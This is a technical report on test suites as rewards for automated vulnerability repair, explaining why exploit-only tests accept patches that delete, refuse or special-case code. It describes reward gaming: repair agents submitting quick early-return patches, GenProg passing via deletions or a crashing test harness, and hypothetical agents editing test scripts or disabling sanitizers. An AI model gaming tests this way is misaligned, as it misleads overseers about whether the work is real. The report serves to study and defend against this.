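# Test suites as rewards for program repair, and why testing only for the bug is not enough

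## How tests become a reward for repairing code

Automated program repair uses software to fix defects in other software. The fix is a patch, a set of edits to the source code that is often only a few lines long. Some defects merely annoy users, but others, called vulnerabilities, let an attacker crash a server, read private memory or run their own code. Vulnerability repair has become its own branch of the field, partly because there are so many vulnerabilities to repair. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK*, a survey of 64 repair tools, that 30,927 vulnerabilities entered the National Vulnerability Database in 2023.

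Nobody can read every patch that a repair system produces, so the system runs tests. A test consists of an input and an oracle, which is a way of judging what the program does with that input. The oracle may be an assertion that the output equals a stated value, a crash detector, a second program whose output serves as the standard, or a person.

An exploit test runs an input known to trigger the vulnerability and passes if the harm no longer occurs. (Many papers call this input a proof of concept, or PoC, or a proof of vulnerability, or PoV.) A functional test checks that the program gives the right result on an input it ought to handle. The oracle, which decides whether a test passes, is usually easier to provide for an exploit test, because a crash detector is enough, whereas a functional test needs someone to know the right result and write it down. The crash detector is typically a sanitizer,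 a set of extra checks that the compiler builds into the program so that it stops with a report when it touches memory it shouldn't.

According to Hu and colleagues, a tool for repairing ordinary bugs typically starts from test cases that developers wrote, some passing and some failing, while a tool for repairing vulnerabilities often starts from a single exploit. That exploit usually comes from fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs until one breaks it) and is hard to turn into an ordinary test case. The repair therefore starts with a precise example of what the program must not do, but sometimes with very little information about its required behavior.

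### One repair attempt

A bug in the PHP interpreter is a good example. PHP's `range()` function returns a list of values between two endpoints, which may be numbers or strings. To decide whether to treat the endpoints as strings, the code added two internal type codes and compared the sum with a threshold. For some mixtures of types, this comparison gave the wrong result, and the function crashed when it read a non-string value as a string. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) and a related paper, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026), both use this bug as their example.

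The repair system first receives the vulnerable source code and some evidence of the bug, though the amount of evidence varies a lot. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a generous case, the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each system in the challenge gets the full source, a crashing input in a container that reproduces the failure, the small program that feeds the input to the code, scripts for the functional tests and, for some tasks, the change that introduced the vulnerability.

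The system then proposes a candidate patch. For `range()`, PHP's developers replaced the faulty arithmetic with a direct check of each endpoint's type, so that mixed endpoints go to the code that handles numbers. An automated repair tool left the arithmetic alone and, just before the crash site, added a guard that raises an error if either endpoint is not a string.

The system next applies the patch to a copy of the program and compiles it. Compilation has to come before the tests because a program that doesn't compile can't crash, and a badly written script could count the absence of a crash as a successful repair. But compiling is a very weak standard by itself. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) mentions patches that simply deleted code as a result of optimising for compilation.

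In the exploit test, Le and colleagues run each exploit ten times, because some bugs, such as race conditions, cause a crash only in some runs. Their script reports failure only if a run ends in a crash related to the vulnerability. If the program rejects the input and exits with an error, it passes. This rule is sensible because rejecting a malicious input is often the right fix, but it also lets the guard pass. The exploit they give calls `range()` with 9.9 and an empty array, and both the developers' patch and the guard stop the crash.

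The system then runs the other tests, starting with the regression suite, which contains the tests the project already had. Yu and colleagues count about 18,700 of these for PHP, and both patches pass them all.

PHP's developers committed another test along with their fix. It calls `range()` with the number 9.9 and the string '0', a mix of types that PHP's documentation allows, and expects ten numbers descending from 9.9 to 0.9. The developers' patch returns this list, but the guard raises an error and so removes documented behavior.

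Last, the results become a number. Write $p$ for the patch. The simplest reward is

$$R_{\text{exploit}}(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the patched program builds and the exploit test passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A fuller reward also requires functional tests. Let $F_i(p)$ be 1 if the patched program passes functional test number $i$ and 0 if it fails. Then

$$R_{\text{full}}(p) = R_{\text{exploit}}(p) \times F_1(p) \times F_2(p) \times \dots \times F_n(p)$$

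which equals 1 only if every test passes. (There are other ways to combine the results, partial credit among them.)

Under $R_{\text{exploit}}$, both `range()` patches earn 1. They still earn 1 under $R_{\text{full}}$ when the regression suite serves as the functional tests $F$. The guard patch falls to 0 only when the developers' new test is added to $F$, so the benefit of $R_{\text{full}}$ in this case depends on the choice of $F$. More generally, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that if the candidate patches stay fixed and the tests behave the same way on every run, adding a required test can only shrink the set of accepted patches or leave it unchanged. Whether the rejected patches are really faulty depends on the new test's oracle.

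### Plausible patches and correct ones

A patch is plausible if it passes every test used to judge it. It is correct if it removes the vulnerability and keeps the program's intended behaviour, whether or not any test checks this. Plausibility depends on which tests are used, so the guard is plausible under PHP's old suite but not under the new one. Correctness does not depend on the tests, which is also why a script cannot simply compute it. In *PATCHISLAND*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) describe a repair system they built for the DARPA contest. They say correctness is extremely difficult to validate automatically in large and complex software, and they designed their system mainly to produce plausible patches. The contest's organisers checked the submitted patches by hand afterwards.

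*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) lists three usual automated checks for a patch: replaying the exploit, rerunning the developers' test suite, and fuzzing for variants of the crash. A patch can pass all three while some other path through the program still leads to the defect.

The literature doesn't use these terms consistently. Xu and colleagues call a patch correct if it prevents the crash and passes the functional tests, but this report calls such a patch plausible. *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark of Python vulnerabilities, counts patches that pass the exploit test, patches that also pass the project's functional tests, and patches that two of the paper's authors judged correct by inspection. The inspectors required more than correctness as defined above, since a patch had to be semantically equivalent to the human fix. Human inspection is also a fallible oracle,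 and the two inspectors disagreed fairly often. Their agreement before discussion was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

There are two ways for a test-based judgment to go wrong. In a false acceptance, a wrong patch passes; the guard under the regression suite is one. In a false rejection, a correct patch fails. Le and colleagues give an example from Fiber, a web framework written in the language Go. An AI agent fixed the vulnerability properly and then, as a conscientious programmer would, extended a test in the project's test file. The evaluation script tried to insert the developers' own test into the same file, the two edits collided, the insertion aborted, and the script recorded a failed repair. Nothing was wrong with the patch. (Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files before they add the developers' test.)

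How bad each error is depends on how the patch is used. Le and colleagues argue that a patch which stops the exploit but breaks a small part of the feature is strictly worse than no fix, since it gives false assurance and hides the underlying flaw. That seems too strong when attackers are already exploiting the bug, because leaving a small part of the feature broken for a week may be acceptable. But it is a fair warning against leaving such a patch in place, and it applies more strongly when the patch is used to train a model.

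### Four kinds of optimiser

A reward has no effect until an optimiser uses it. An optimiser is any process that favours patches with higher reward, and four kinds matter for code repair.

The oldest way to use tests as a reward is to search over edits. GenProg, an early repair program, makes random changes to a faulty program, recombines the variants and runs the tests on each. It keeps the variants that do best on the tests for the next round, and repeats this until one passes them all. Later tools search less randomly. Fix2Fit, for instance, uses fuzzing and the test pass rate to narrow the space of possible patches.

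Large language models made a second method practical: filtering samples. A model produces many repair attempts, a script discards those that fail the tests, and the same model or another one trains on the rest. The tests serve as a reward by determining which attempts enter the training data. Any incorrect patch that passes the tests also becomes a training example, and Le and colleagues warn that it teaches the model to produce superficially similar patches.

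Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts. The model attempts a repair, the tests return a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely and attempts like the unrewarded ones less likely. If the script marks a correct fix as a failure because of a timeout or a conflicting test file, training makes the model less likely to produce similar correct fixes.

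The fourth kind is an agent that needs no training and revises its patch until the tests pass. When a patch fails, the system adds the patch and the error logs to the model's prompt and asks for another attempt, a loop that Xu and colleagues describe in detail. The reward determines when the agent stops, and it also favours whichever patch passes soonest. Kim and colleagues noticed this while developing their system, which runs several agents and takes the first patch that passes. Some agents quickly submitted patches that removed a function or returned early from it, and in projects with few functional tests these often counted as plausible. If all the agents had run in parallel, the fast and careless ones would have tended to win, so Kim and colleagues ran the better agents first.

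Search and revision use the reward to choose a patch for one bug, so a mistake in the tests leads to one bad patch. Filtering and reinforcement learning change the model, so the same mistake can carry over to bugs that those tests never touched. In all four, the tests that steered the optimiser can no longer serve as independent evidence about its output, which is easy to overlook when reporting results. *P2Patch* (2026) describes repair systems that use the same evidence to guide the patch and then to decide whether it succeeded. Wu and colleagues count a test as visible to the search if its result influenced which patch the system chose, even if the system never saw the test's source code. Only held-out tests, which neither the reward nor the optimiser uses, give a separate check.

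### What repair tools run

Yu and colleagues sorted 24 earlier repair tools by how their creators decided that a patch worked.

| What decides | Tools, as sorted by Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The exploit alone | ExtractFix, CodeRover-S, SAVER, VFix, CrashFixer |
| The exploit and the project's existing tests | CrashRepair, CPR, Fix2Fit, PatchAgent, San2Patch, WilliamT, VulnFix, Zero-Shot |
| A person's judgment | Conch, FixMorph, SkyPort, TSBPort, PortGPT, Senx, APPatch, VRpilot |
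| Textual similarity to the developers' patch | VulMaster, VulRepair, VRepair |

Similarity scores are easy to compute but poor evidence, since one wrong variable name can ruin a patch that otherwise matches the developers' almost word for word. They can also penalise correct patches. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed from the developers' code. Human comparison is more accurate but too slow to use on every patch. The remaining option is to run tests, which Yu and colleagues describe as the predominant method. They suppose it is popular because it needs no human effort and resembles the checks that mature projects already run before accepting new code.

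The counts in the table are rough because the categories are not clear-cut. Hu and colleagues, working from a larger set of tools, also separate those that retest the patched program with a known exploit (such as Senx and OSSPatcher) from those that run both passing and failing test cases (such as GenProg and Fix2Fit). But they put VFix in the second group, while Yu and colleagues list it as running only the exploit. Hu and colleagues also place ExtractFix among methods that check a patch by logical analysis without running the program. Some tools use more than one method, and a paper's evaluation may differ from what the tool does internally. Even so, both practices are clearly common.

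Benchmarks, the shared problem sets used to compare repair systems, also differ in how they judge a patch. Of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues examined, SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix's own set use the exploit alone. PatchAgent and Vul4C add the project's regression tests. Vul4J uses tests from the developers' fix that demonstrate the vulnerability. Four others, including the widely used SWE-bench, use test suites without a separate exploit. The remaining three supply nothing to run.

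Yu and colleagues found no recent repair system that also checked its patches against the tests developers added with their own fix. Of the 24 tools in their table, 13 test patches by running the exploit, with or without the project's existing tests. The guard in `range()` would have passed all 13 of these procedures.

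## What a patch can do and still pass an exploit test

Anyone building a reward for repairs should first write down what a repair has to achieve, because a test suite can check only some cases of that requirement. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025), another survey of the field, covers 79 papers and defines an effective security fix as a patch that removes the given vulnerability, introduces no new bug or vulnerability, and preserves the program's original functionality. The functionality requirement appears only in the survey's definition of validation. The survey defines patch generation as changing the program at the vulnerable locations to fix the vulnerability. A reward automates validation, so if its tests ignore functionality, no other stage requires the patch to preserve it.

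The same survey cites an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% failing to remove the vulnerability completely and 5% introducing a new one. Those two groups add up to the full 12%, so the count has no category for patches that remove the vulnerability by breaking the feature.

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* how Anthropic used a Claude model to find 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. They write that a good patching agent needs to verify at least that the vulnerability is gone and that the intended functionality is still there. For their own bug fixes, they built tools that tried to trigger the original bug again after each proposed fix and separately ran test suites to catch regressions. They say that a reliable way to check both properties dramatically improves an agent's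 output, but they give no figures. They call passing both checks the minimum for a plausible patch and do not promise that such a patch is fit to merge.

Neither statement specifies what the program should now do with the input that used to crash it. The original functionality can't settle this, since the original program crashed on that input. The patched program could return an error, cut the input down to an acceptable size, or make room for it, and all of these would pass an exploit test.

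*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* presents Kumushi, a repair agent whose prompt instructs the model to reject invalid input with an error rather than clamp it (replace a bad value with the nearest permitted one), because clamping hides malformed data that can do damage later. The prompt also forbids enlarging buffers as a fix. But Kumushi's verifier counts any run without a sanitizer report as a success, whatever the program did with the input, so it doesn't enforce the rule about rejection.

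These defaults are sensible, but they have exceptions. One of Kumushi's own patches, for the XML library libxml2, clamps how far the parser steps back through its input, so that its position cannot fall before the start of the buffer. The paper classes this as a repair of the root cause. Similarly, a larger buffer is a proper fix if the program ought to accept larger inputs. Somebody has to look up or decide whether it should before writing the tests.

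### Five patches for one bug

Suppose a server receives messages that contain a user's name. The first byte of a message gives the length of the name, n, and the name follows. This function copies the name into a 64-byte buffer and returns its length:

```c
/* received = number of bytes that arrived after the length byte */
int read_name(const uint8_t *msg, size_t received, uint8_t name[64]) {
    size_t n = msg[0];
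    memcpy(name, msg + 1, n);
    return n;
}
```

The function never checks n, which is a single byte and can be as large as 255. A large n makes the copy run past the end of the buffer, and the attacker chooses what gets written there. Less obviously, if n is larger than the number of bytes that arrived, the copy reads past the end of the message and puts whatever lies next in memory into the name.

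The exploit is a message with n = 200 followed by 200 bytes. It writes 136 bytes beyond the buffer, and a sanitizer stops the program at the copy.

Assume that the server's documentation limits names to 64 bytes. The required behaviour is then easy to state. If n is at most 64 and at least n bytes arrived, the function returns those n bytes. For any other message it returns an error. It never reads outside the message or writes outside the buffer. (If the documentation allowed names of 255 bytes, the right repair would be a bigger buffer, and refusing the exploit's message would itself be a mistake.)

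Here are five candidate patches:

- Patch A returns an error if n exceeds 64 or the number of bytes received, and otherwise returns the name.
- Patch B removes the copy and always returns an empty name.
- Patch C returns an error for every message.
- Patch D returns an error only when n = 200.
- Patch E returns an error when n exceeds 16.

All five pass the exploit test. Patches A, C, D and E return an error before they reach the copy, and patch B has no copy left. The sanitizer has nothing to report, so every patch earns a reward of 1 under $R_{\text{exploit}}$. Other messages separate them:

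| Message | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 200, 200 bytes follow (the exploit) | error | empty name | error | error | error |
| n = 5, "Alice" follows | Alice | empty name | error | Alice | Alice |
| n = 40, a 40-byte name follows | the name | empty name | error | the name | error |
| n = 199, 199 bytes follow | error | empty name | error | writes past the buffer | error |
| n = 10, only 3 bytes follow | error | empty name | error | reads past the message | reads past the message |

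When enough bytes arrive, lengths 0 to 64 are valid and the other 191 of the 256 possible lengths overflow the buffer. The exploit test tries one overflowing length and no valid ones. Patch D blocks that length, but the other 190 still overflow. Patch E rejects 48 of the 65 valid lengths. It also never compares n with the number of bytes received, so a short message can still leak memory. Among the valid lengths, Patch B gives the right answer only for zero.

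This report calls patch B a deletion, patch C a refusal, patch D a special case and patch E an over-restriction. The guard in PHP's `range()` is an over-restriction because it rejects mixed endpoints that the documentation allows. Kim and colleagues' fast agents, which removed a function or returned early from it, produced deletions and refusals. An early repair program made a mistake much like patch B's when it changed a sorting program to return an empty list.

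A deletion can also break the rule against new vulnerabilities. If another part of the server treats an empty name as a match for any user, patch B has introduced a vulnerability. Patch C at least returns an error that the caller can notice.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* has a finer classification of nine kinds of symptom fix, based on patches that suppressed a crash without repairing the underlying defect. Patch D matches the kind called a trigger block, which blocks one observed form of input without enforcing the general rule. Value masking hides a bad value by clamping it or substituting a default. Lifetime masking keeps an object in memory, which hides that the program would have freed it at the wrong time. A downstream guard protects one caller of a faulty function and leaves the other callers exposed.

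All nine describe a defect that survives the patch, not a feature that the patch breaks. That is understandable, because every patch in the sample had already passed the project's own tests, and the human raters were sorting patches by whether the defect was gone. But the classification has no obvious place for patch C, which makes the faulty copy unreachable.

The form of an edit doesn't show whether it is correct, either. The most common kind of symptom fix in that sample is the crash-site guard, a check placed immediately before the operation that fails. Patch A has the same form, but it is a real fix because the bad length enters the program one line earlier and no other code uses it. If a program read the length in one module and used it in five others, the same check in one of the five would leave the other four vulnerable.

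### Why more exploits are not enough

Patch D fails as soon as the suite includes a second exploit with n = 199, so collecting more exploits looks like a natural remedy. It does nothing about patches B and C, and the reason is general:

1. An exploit test fails a patch only if the harm occurs while the patched program handles the exploit.
2. A program that does nothing with its input never causes the harm.
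3. So any number of exploit tests will accept a program that does nothing.
4. Only a test that requires a right result can reject it.

The argument rests on a distinction that Lamport (1977) drew in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* between two kinds of claim that one has to prove about a program. A safety property is a claim that something will not happen, and a liveness property is a claim that something must happen. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

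A program can satisfy a safety property without doing anything useful, as one of Lamport's proofs shows. A producer puts messages into a buffer and a consumer takes them out. Lamport proves that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. For this proof, he allows executions in which only one of the two processes ever runs. If only the consumer runs, it checks an empty buffer forever and no message is delivered, but the safety property still holds. He has to exclude such executions only when he proves liveness.

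Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of program states, written $\sigma$. (If the program stops, its last state repeats forever.) A property $P$ is a set of executions. It is a safety property if every execution outside $P$ reaches a point from which no continuation can bring it back into $P$:

$$\forall \sigma:\quad \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\, \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

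Here $\sigma_i$ stands for the first $i$ states of the execution and $\beta$ for any infinite continuation. A buffer overflow fits this definition because once the copy has written a 65th byte, nothing the program does later can make the run free of overflows. Alpern and Schneider point out that such a violation always occurs at an identifiable moment. A sanitizer can therefore serve as an oracle just by stopping the program at that moment.

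A liveness property is one that every finite beginning $\alpha$ can still go on to satisfy:

$$\forall \alpha\;\, \exists \beta:\quad \alpha\beta \in P$$

"The server eventually answers" is an example. However long the server has been silent, it could still answer.

According to the programming newsletter Computer Things, a system satisfies all safety properties if it "just sits there and does nothing", which matters for rewards. This is right as an informal rule but too strong as a claim about the formal definition, and the exceptions matter for using the argument carefully.

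A deadline is one exception. A server that does nothing violates the requirement "the server answers within one second." This is still a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, because no later answer can repair the violation once the second has passed.

The other exception is wrong answers. Lamport's example of a safety property is partial correctness, which means that a program that starts with the correct input cannot stop without producing the correct output. Patch B violates partial correctness because it stops and returns an empty name when it receives Alice's message. A program that looped forever would satisfy partial correctness because it would never stop.

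Neither exception undermines the argument, which relies only on the narrower claim in the numbered list, that a program which does nothing causes no memory error. But it is wrong to say that exploit tests check safety and functional tests check liveness, because every test run is finite and no finite run can refute a liveness property. A functional test with a time limit checks that the output is correct and that it arrives by a deadline, and both are formally safety properties. For someone building a reward, the useful distinction is between testing that a program avoids a harm and testing that it produces a required result.

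Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let $P$ be the full requirement for one valid message: the function eventually returns the right name and never touches memory it shouldn't. The safety property in their construction is $\bar{P}$, the smallest one that contains $P$. It allows every execution that never touches forbidden memory and never returns a wrong answer. The executions in $\bar{P}$ but not in $P$ are the ones that never return an answer at all. A specification made only of prohibitions can't exclude these executions, even if it excludes every other incorrect one. An exploit test is much weaker than $\bar{P}$ because it doesn't forbid wrong answers either, so patches B and C pass by returning an empty name or an error.

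Adding exploits to the suite catches more faulty patches, but not those that drop the feature. A fuzzer that starts from the original exploit and varies the length byte would soon reject patch D, and one that also shortened the message would reject patch E. It would also reject an attempt at patch A that checked n against 64 but not against the number of bytes received. Neither fuzzer would ever reject patch B or patch C, however long it ran. A suite that grows only by adding exploits therefore rejects flawed attempts to keep the feature and accepts patches that drop it, which strengthens an optimiser's incentive to delete code.

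Functional tests alone don't check whether the vulnerability is fixed. A test that sends "Alice" and expects "Alice" rejects patches B and C, but it accepts patch D, patch E and the original vulnerable function, so the suite needs both functional and exploit tests.

### When deletion is right, and when the model fixes the bug anyway

Sometimes deleting or disabling code is the correct repair, so a reward that punishes deletion could punish good work. A bug in mruby, a small interpreter for the Ruby language, is an example. Its compiler sometimes replaces an instruction with a more efficient one. In one situation, it replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after setting the target of a jump. The jump then landed in the middle of the new instruction, so the interpreter treated data as an instruction and eventually read past the end of a table.

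*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* compares two agents' patches for this bug. Kumushi added a check before the read from the table, which stopped the crash but did not fix the compiler. Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, wrote its own tool for displaying the compiled instructions, noticed that the jump was one byte off, and made the compiler skip the replacement in that situation. The developers' fix blocks the same replacement. The better patch therefore disables part of the program, but that part is only an optimisation. A Ruby program should give the same results without it, so a functional test that runs Ruby programs and compares their output would accept the patch.

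This also answers the critic more generally. A functional test penalises a patch for missing results, not for missing lines of code, so a deletion that loses no results passes. The objection does count against a cruder safeguard, such as a rule that rejects any patch that removes more lines than it adds.

Sometimes the developers would rather lose the feature, perhaps an old debugging command that nobody uses. The intended behaviour has then changed, and they should delete the tests for that command. Somebody responsible for the project has to make that decision, because an exploit test gives the same result whether the deleted feature was worthless or essential.

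It's hard to say how often deletion is the right fix. The same paper sorts 248 patches that repaired the root cause into eight strategies. The most common is bounds checks, with 85 patches, and none is called deletion. That is only weak evidence that deletion is rare, because the categories describe the fault that the patch repaired. A patch that removed a faulty branch could be counted as a "control-flow fix".

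A second, more practical objection is that a capable model may write the real fix anyway, so the exploit test's weakness wouldn't matter. There is decent evidence for this. Three raters judged each of 305 plausible patches from the two agents, and by majority vote 77.8% of Codex's and 84.9% of Kumushi's repaired the root cause. Kumushi's prompt includes a ranking of good and bad fixes, but Codex achieved its result without any guidance on quality. Even a model told to write a wrong patch that passes will sometimes return the real fix.

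However, besides the exploit test, each of these patches had passed the project's existing tests and survived twelve hours of fuzzing for variants of the crash. The percentages therefore don't show how often an agent would write a real fix if the exploit were the only check. They also measure whether the defect is gone, not whether every feature still works.

An agent can also find the right fix and not submit it. In libsndfile, a library for reading audio files, a malformed file could declare a block size that didn't fit its number of channels, making the decoding loop run past the end of a buffer. Codex worked out the correct rule while reasoning about the bug: after subtracting four bytes per channel, the block size must divide evenly by four times the number of channels. It then read more of the surrounding code, dropped the rule, and submitted a patch that kept a weaker check on the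 block size and guarded each write in the loop. Kumushi put the full rule where the program first reads the header. Both patches passed every automated check. The paper attributes Codex's choice to the extra code it read, which may be right, but the tests also gave Codex no reason to return to the full rule.

The objection is partly true. If the model already tends to write real fixes, an exploit test can usefully filter out its failed attempts. But the test cannot create or preserve that tendency, because patches A and B earn the same reward. A builder who uses only an exploit test is therefore relying on the model having learned to write real fixes elsewhere.

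### Weak tests and tests the optimiser can change

Patches B to E change only the program. The exploit test runs as its designer intended, on the exploit the designer chose. It correctly reports that no memory error occurred, so the fault is in what the test checks.

A repair agent with access to the whole project could also get the same reward without changing the vulnerable function. It could edit the test script so that it always reports success, empty the file that holds the exploit, or change the build settings so that the compiler leaves the sanitizer out. Even an excellent test could then miss the bug, because it would no longer run as its designer set it up.

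The two problems need different remedies. Running the tests from a clean copy that the agent cannot touch stops the tampering, but patches B to E would still pass. Adding a test that expects "Alice" stops patches B and C, but doesn't help if the agent can delete that test. It's worth finding out which problem led to a suspicious patch before changing anything.

Patch D comes closest to tampering because it exploits knowledge of the test. Its only purpose is to detect the length used there. But it leaves the test intact, and a different exploit exposes it, so for practical purposes it is a case of weak testing.

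Kumushi's prompt includes a rule that the model may patch only the project's source code and must never edit the build files or test scripts. The model can ignore this rule, so a reward needs a safeguard that still works when it does. The safeguard must also allow innocent edits to test files, like the one in the Fiber case.

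## Early repair programs that passed tests by deleting code

Search programs were passing tests by deleting features years before language models could repair code. They did not understand what the code was for and could not cheat on purpose. Most of the bugs were not vulnerabilities, and the suites included functional tests, so these rewards were stronger than a test that only checks whether an exploit still works. The search programs still deleted features because a suite can have many functional tests but none for the feature that contains the bug.

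### How GenProg searched

GenProg (2009) mutates and recombines random patches until one passes every test or time runs out. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works. GenProg records which statements each test executes and focuses its edits on those that failing tests execute. Each edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replaces one statement with a copy of another. GenProg picks variants for the next round at random, weighted by their test scores. When a patch passes every test, GenProg removes its unnecessary edits.

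The score is a weighted sum of passed tests. If $T_i(p)$ is 1 when the program with patch $p$ passes test $i$ and 0 when it fails, and $w_i$ is the weight of that test, then

$$f(p) = \sum_i w_i\,T_i(p)$$

For most bugs in GenProg's main benchmark, the unpatched program failed only one test, and so did many useless variants of it. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) point out in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that such a score gives the search no gradual improvement to follow, so the search easily becomes random. A related tool, RSRepair, replaced the genetic search with random edits, and its developers reported that it found patches faster.

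The three kinds of edit differ in how likely they are to work. GenProg never writes new code, so it can make a correct insertion only if the right statement, with the right variable names, already exists somewhere in the program. Qi and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,000 human commits in which existing lines of code could supply only 3 to 17% of the changes. Deletion needs no statement to copy, and if a statement causes a test to fail, removing it is often the easiest way to make the test pass.

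### What the published patches did

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs. RSRepair's developers reported fixing all 24 bugs they tried, and a third tool, AE, produced patches for 54 of the 105. Qi and colleagues downloaded the patches and test suites. They applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the test inputs and compared its output with the correct output. Most of the patches failed tests they had supposedly passed.

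GenProg had 304 such patches, all from two faulty test setups. The image library libtiff accounted for 137. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the program exited with code 0, which normally signals success, so a tool that wrote a garbled image could pass.

The other 167 were patches for PHP. PHP's test script is written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter. The program that ran the tests then discarded the lowest eight bits of the returned status and accepted the patch if the rest were zero, as they are after a segmentation fault. A patch could therefore pass by making the interpreter crash while it ran the test script. GenProg was editing the interpreter that ran the tests, not the test files, so protecting the files would not have helped. The script that computes a reward has to run on software that the patch cannot affect.

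Qi and colleagues then read each of the 181 plausible patches in context and found that only 12 were correct. For every patch they judged wrong, they had a test that exposed the fault, so their verdicts are unusually easy to check. This is important because two of the researchers, Long and Rinard, had built competing repair tools.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs tried | 105 | 24 | 105 | 105 |
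| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 | – |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 | – |
| Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 | – |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 | – |
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The last column belongs to Kali, a tool that Qi and colleagues built after seeing the other results.

Of the 181 plausible patches, 163 were equivalent to deleting one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit`, though many looked more complicated. Qi and colleagues found that these patches commonly passed because the failing test was the only one that exercised the feature. Removing the feature made that test pass, and no other test checked whether the feature still worked. One such patch left the compression tool gzip unable to do standard decompression.

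Some deletions created vulnerabilities. In libtiff, a check against integer overflow was written incorrectly, and one functional test triggered it when it should not have fired. The suite had no exploit test to confirm that the check fired when it should, so patches could pass by removing it. Those patches reopened CVE-2006-2025, an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code.

Crash detection works better against partial deletions than against a patch that rejects every input, because partial deletions often damage the surrounding code. Opad, a filter that Yang and colleagues published in 2017, generates new test inputs and checks only for crashes and memory errors. It filtered out 321 of 427 wrong patches from GenProg, AE, Kali and a later tool called SPR. Detecting some of the other 106 would require an oracle that specifies the correct output.

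In his master's thesis, Qi (2015) examined GenProg's eleven earliest patches, from 2009. Nine simply removed functionality, and the two correct ones were for demonstration programs of fewer than 30 lines. The patch for the web server nullhttpd removed the comparison that recognises a POST request, the kind a browser typically sends when a user submits a form, so the server answered every POST request with an error. For `look`, a tool that finds lines in a file, one patch made the program exit before printing anything. It passed because the correct output in every test was empty.

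### Kali, which could only remove code

If most successful patches are deletions, a tool that only deletes code should do as well as GenProg. Kali tests this idea with three kinds of edit: forcing an `if` condition to be always true or always false, inserting a `return`, or removing a statement.

Kali first ranks statements by how many failing tests execute them, breaking ties in favour of statements that fewer passing tests execute. For the top 500, it tries every condition change, then every `return`, then every removal. This ranking is a normal way to locate a bug, but it also favours lightly tested code, where a deletion is least likely to make another test fail.

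Kali had fewer than 1,700 candidate patches to try for each bug it patched, and it usually found a plausible one within tens of minutes. On the 105 bugs, with the test scripts fixed, it matched or beat all three older tools. Kali also searched the whole program, while GenProg needed a developer to name the file to patch.

The comparison with Kali undermines the older tools' results more than a count of wrong patches could. Kali cannot write new logic, yet it passed the tests as often as they did, so a high pass rate is weak evidence that a tool can repair programs. Anyone who plans to train or select on a test suite can first check whether patches that only delete code pass it, and any that do are worth inspecting.

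Three of Kali's patches were correct. In Python, it removed the code that handled two-digit years, as the developers had. In PHP, it disabled an `if` statement that the developers had deleted from a string-comparison function. Qi and colleagues note that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes in functionality, so a benchmark of this kind can include features that the developers meant to drop.

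Even a wrong deletion may be useful temporarily. Some patches fixed a memory error by never freeing the memory, which replaces a crash with a slow leak. Human programmers sometimes do the same.

### What happened with better tests

Qi and colleagues next repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests and ran it again, GenProg found no patches.

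The better suite rejected incorrect patches, but GenProg still did not produce a correct one. One likely reason is that GenProg's search space rarely contains a correct patch. SPR, which Long and Rinard built, searches a richer set of edits that contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs. GenProg's search space contains only three of those patches.

Having a correct patch in the search space isn't enough either. SPR had one for each of those 20 bugs, but its first patch to pass the tests was correct for 12. For the other eight, an incorrect patch passed first. Prophet, a later system, produced correct patches for 14 bugs by using information that the tests did not contain. It learned from past human patches which edits tend to be right, and tried those first.

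ClearView, an early system aimed at security, watched a program in normal use and learned rules that held in every healthy execution. When an attack broke one of these rules, ClearView patched the running program to enforce the rule. A hostile team attacked Firefox through ten vulnerabilities, and ClearView stopped nine of the attacks. The team also chose 57 harmless web pages that ClearView had not seen, and the patched browser displayed them all correctly. Qi and colleagues judged at least four of the nine patches correct. The trial was small, but unlike the GenProg evaluations, it checked working behaviour on inputs that had played no part in making the patch.

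Smith and colleagues built a much larger experiment around that kind of check. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the other, which reached every branch of a model solution. One suite could therefore guide the repair while the other was held out.

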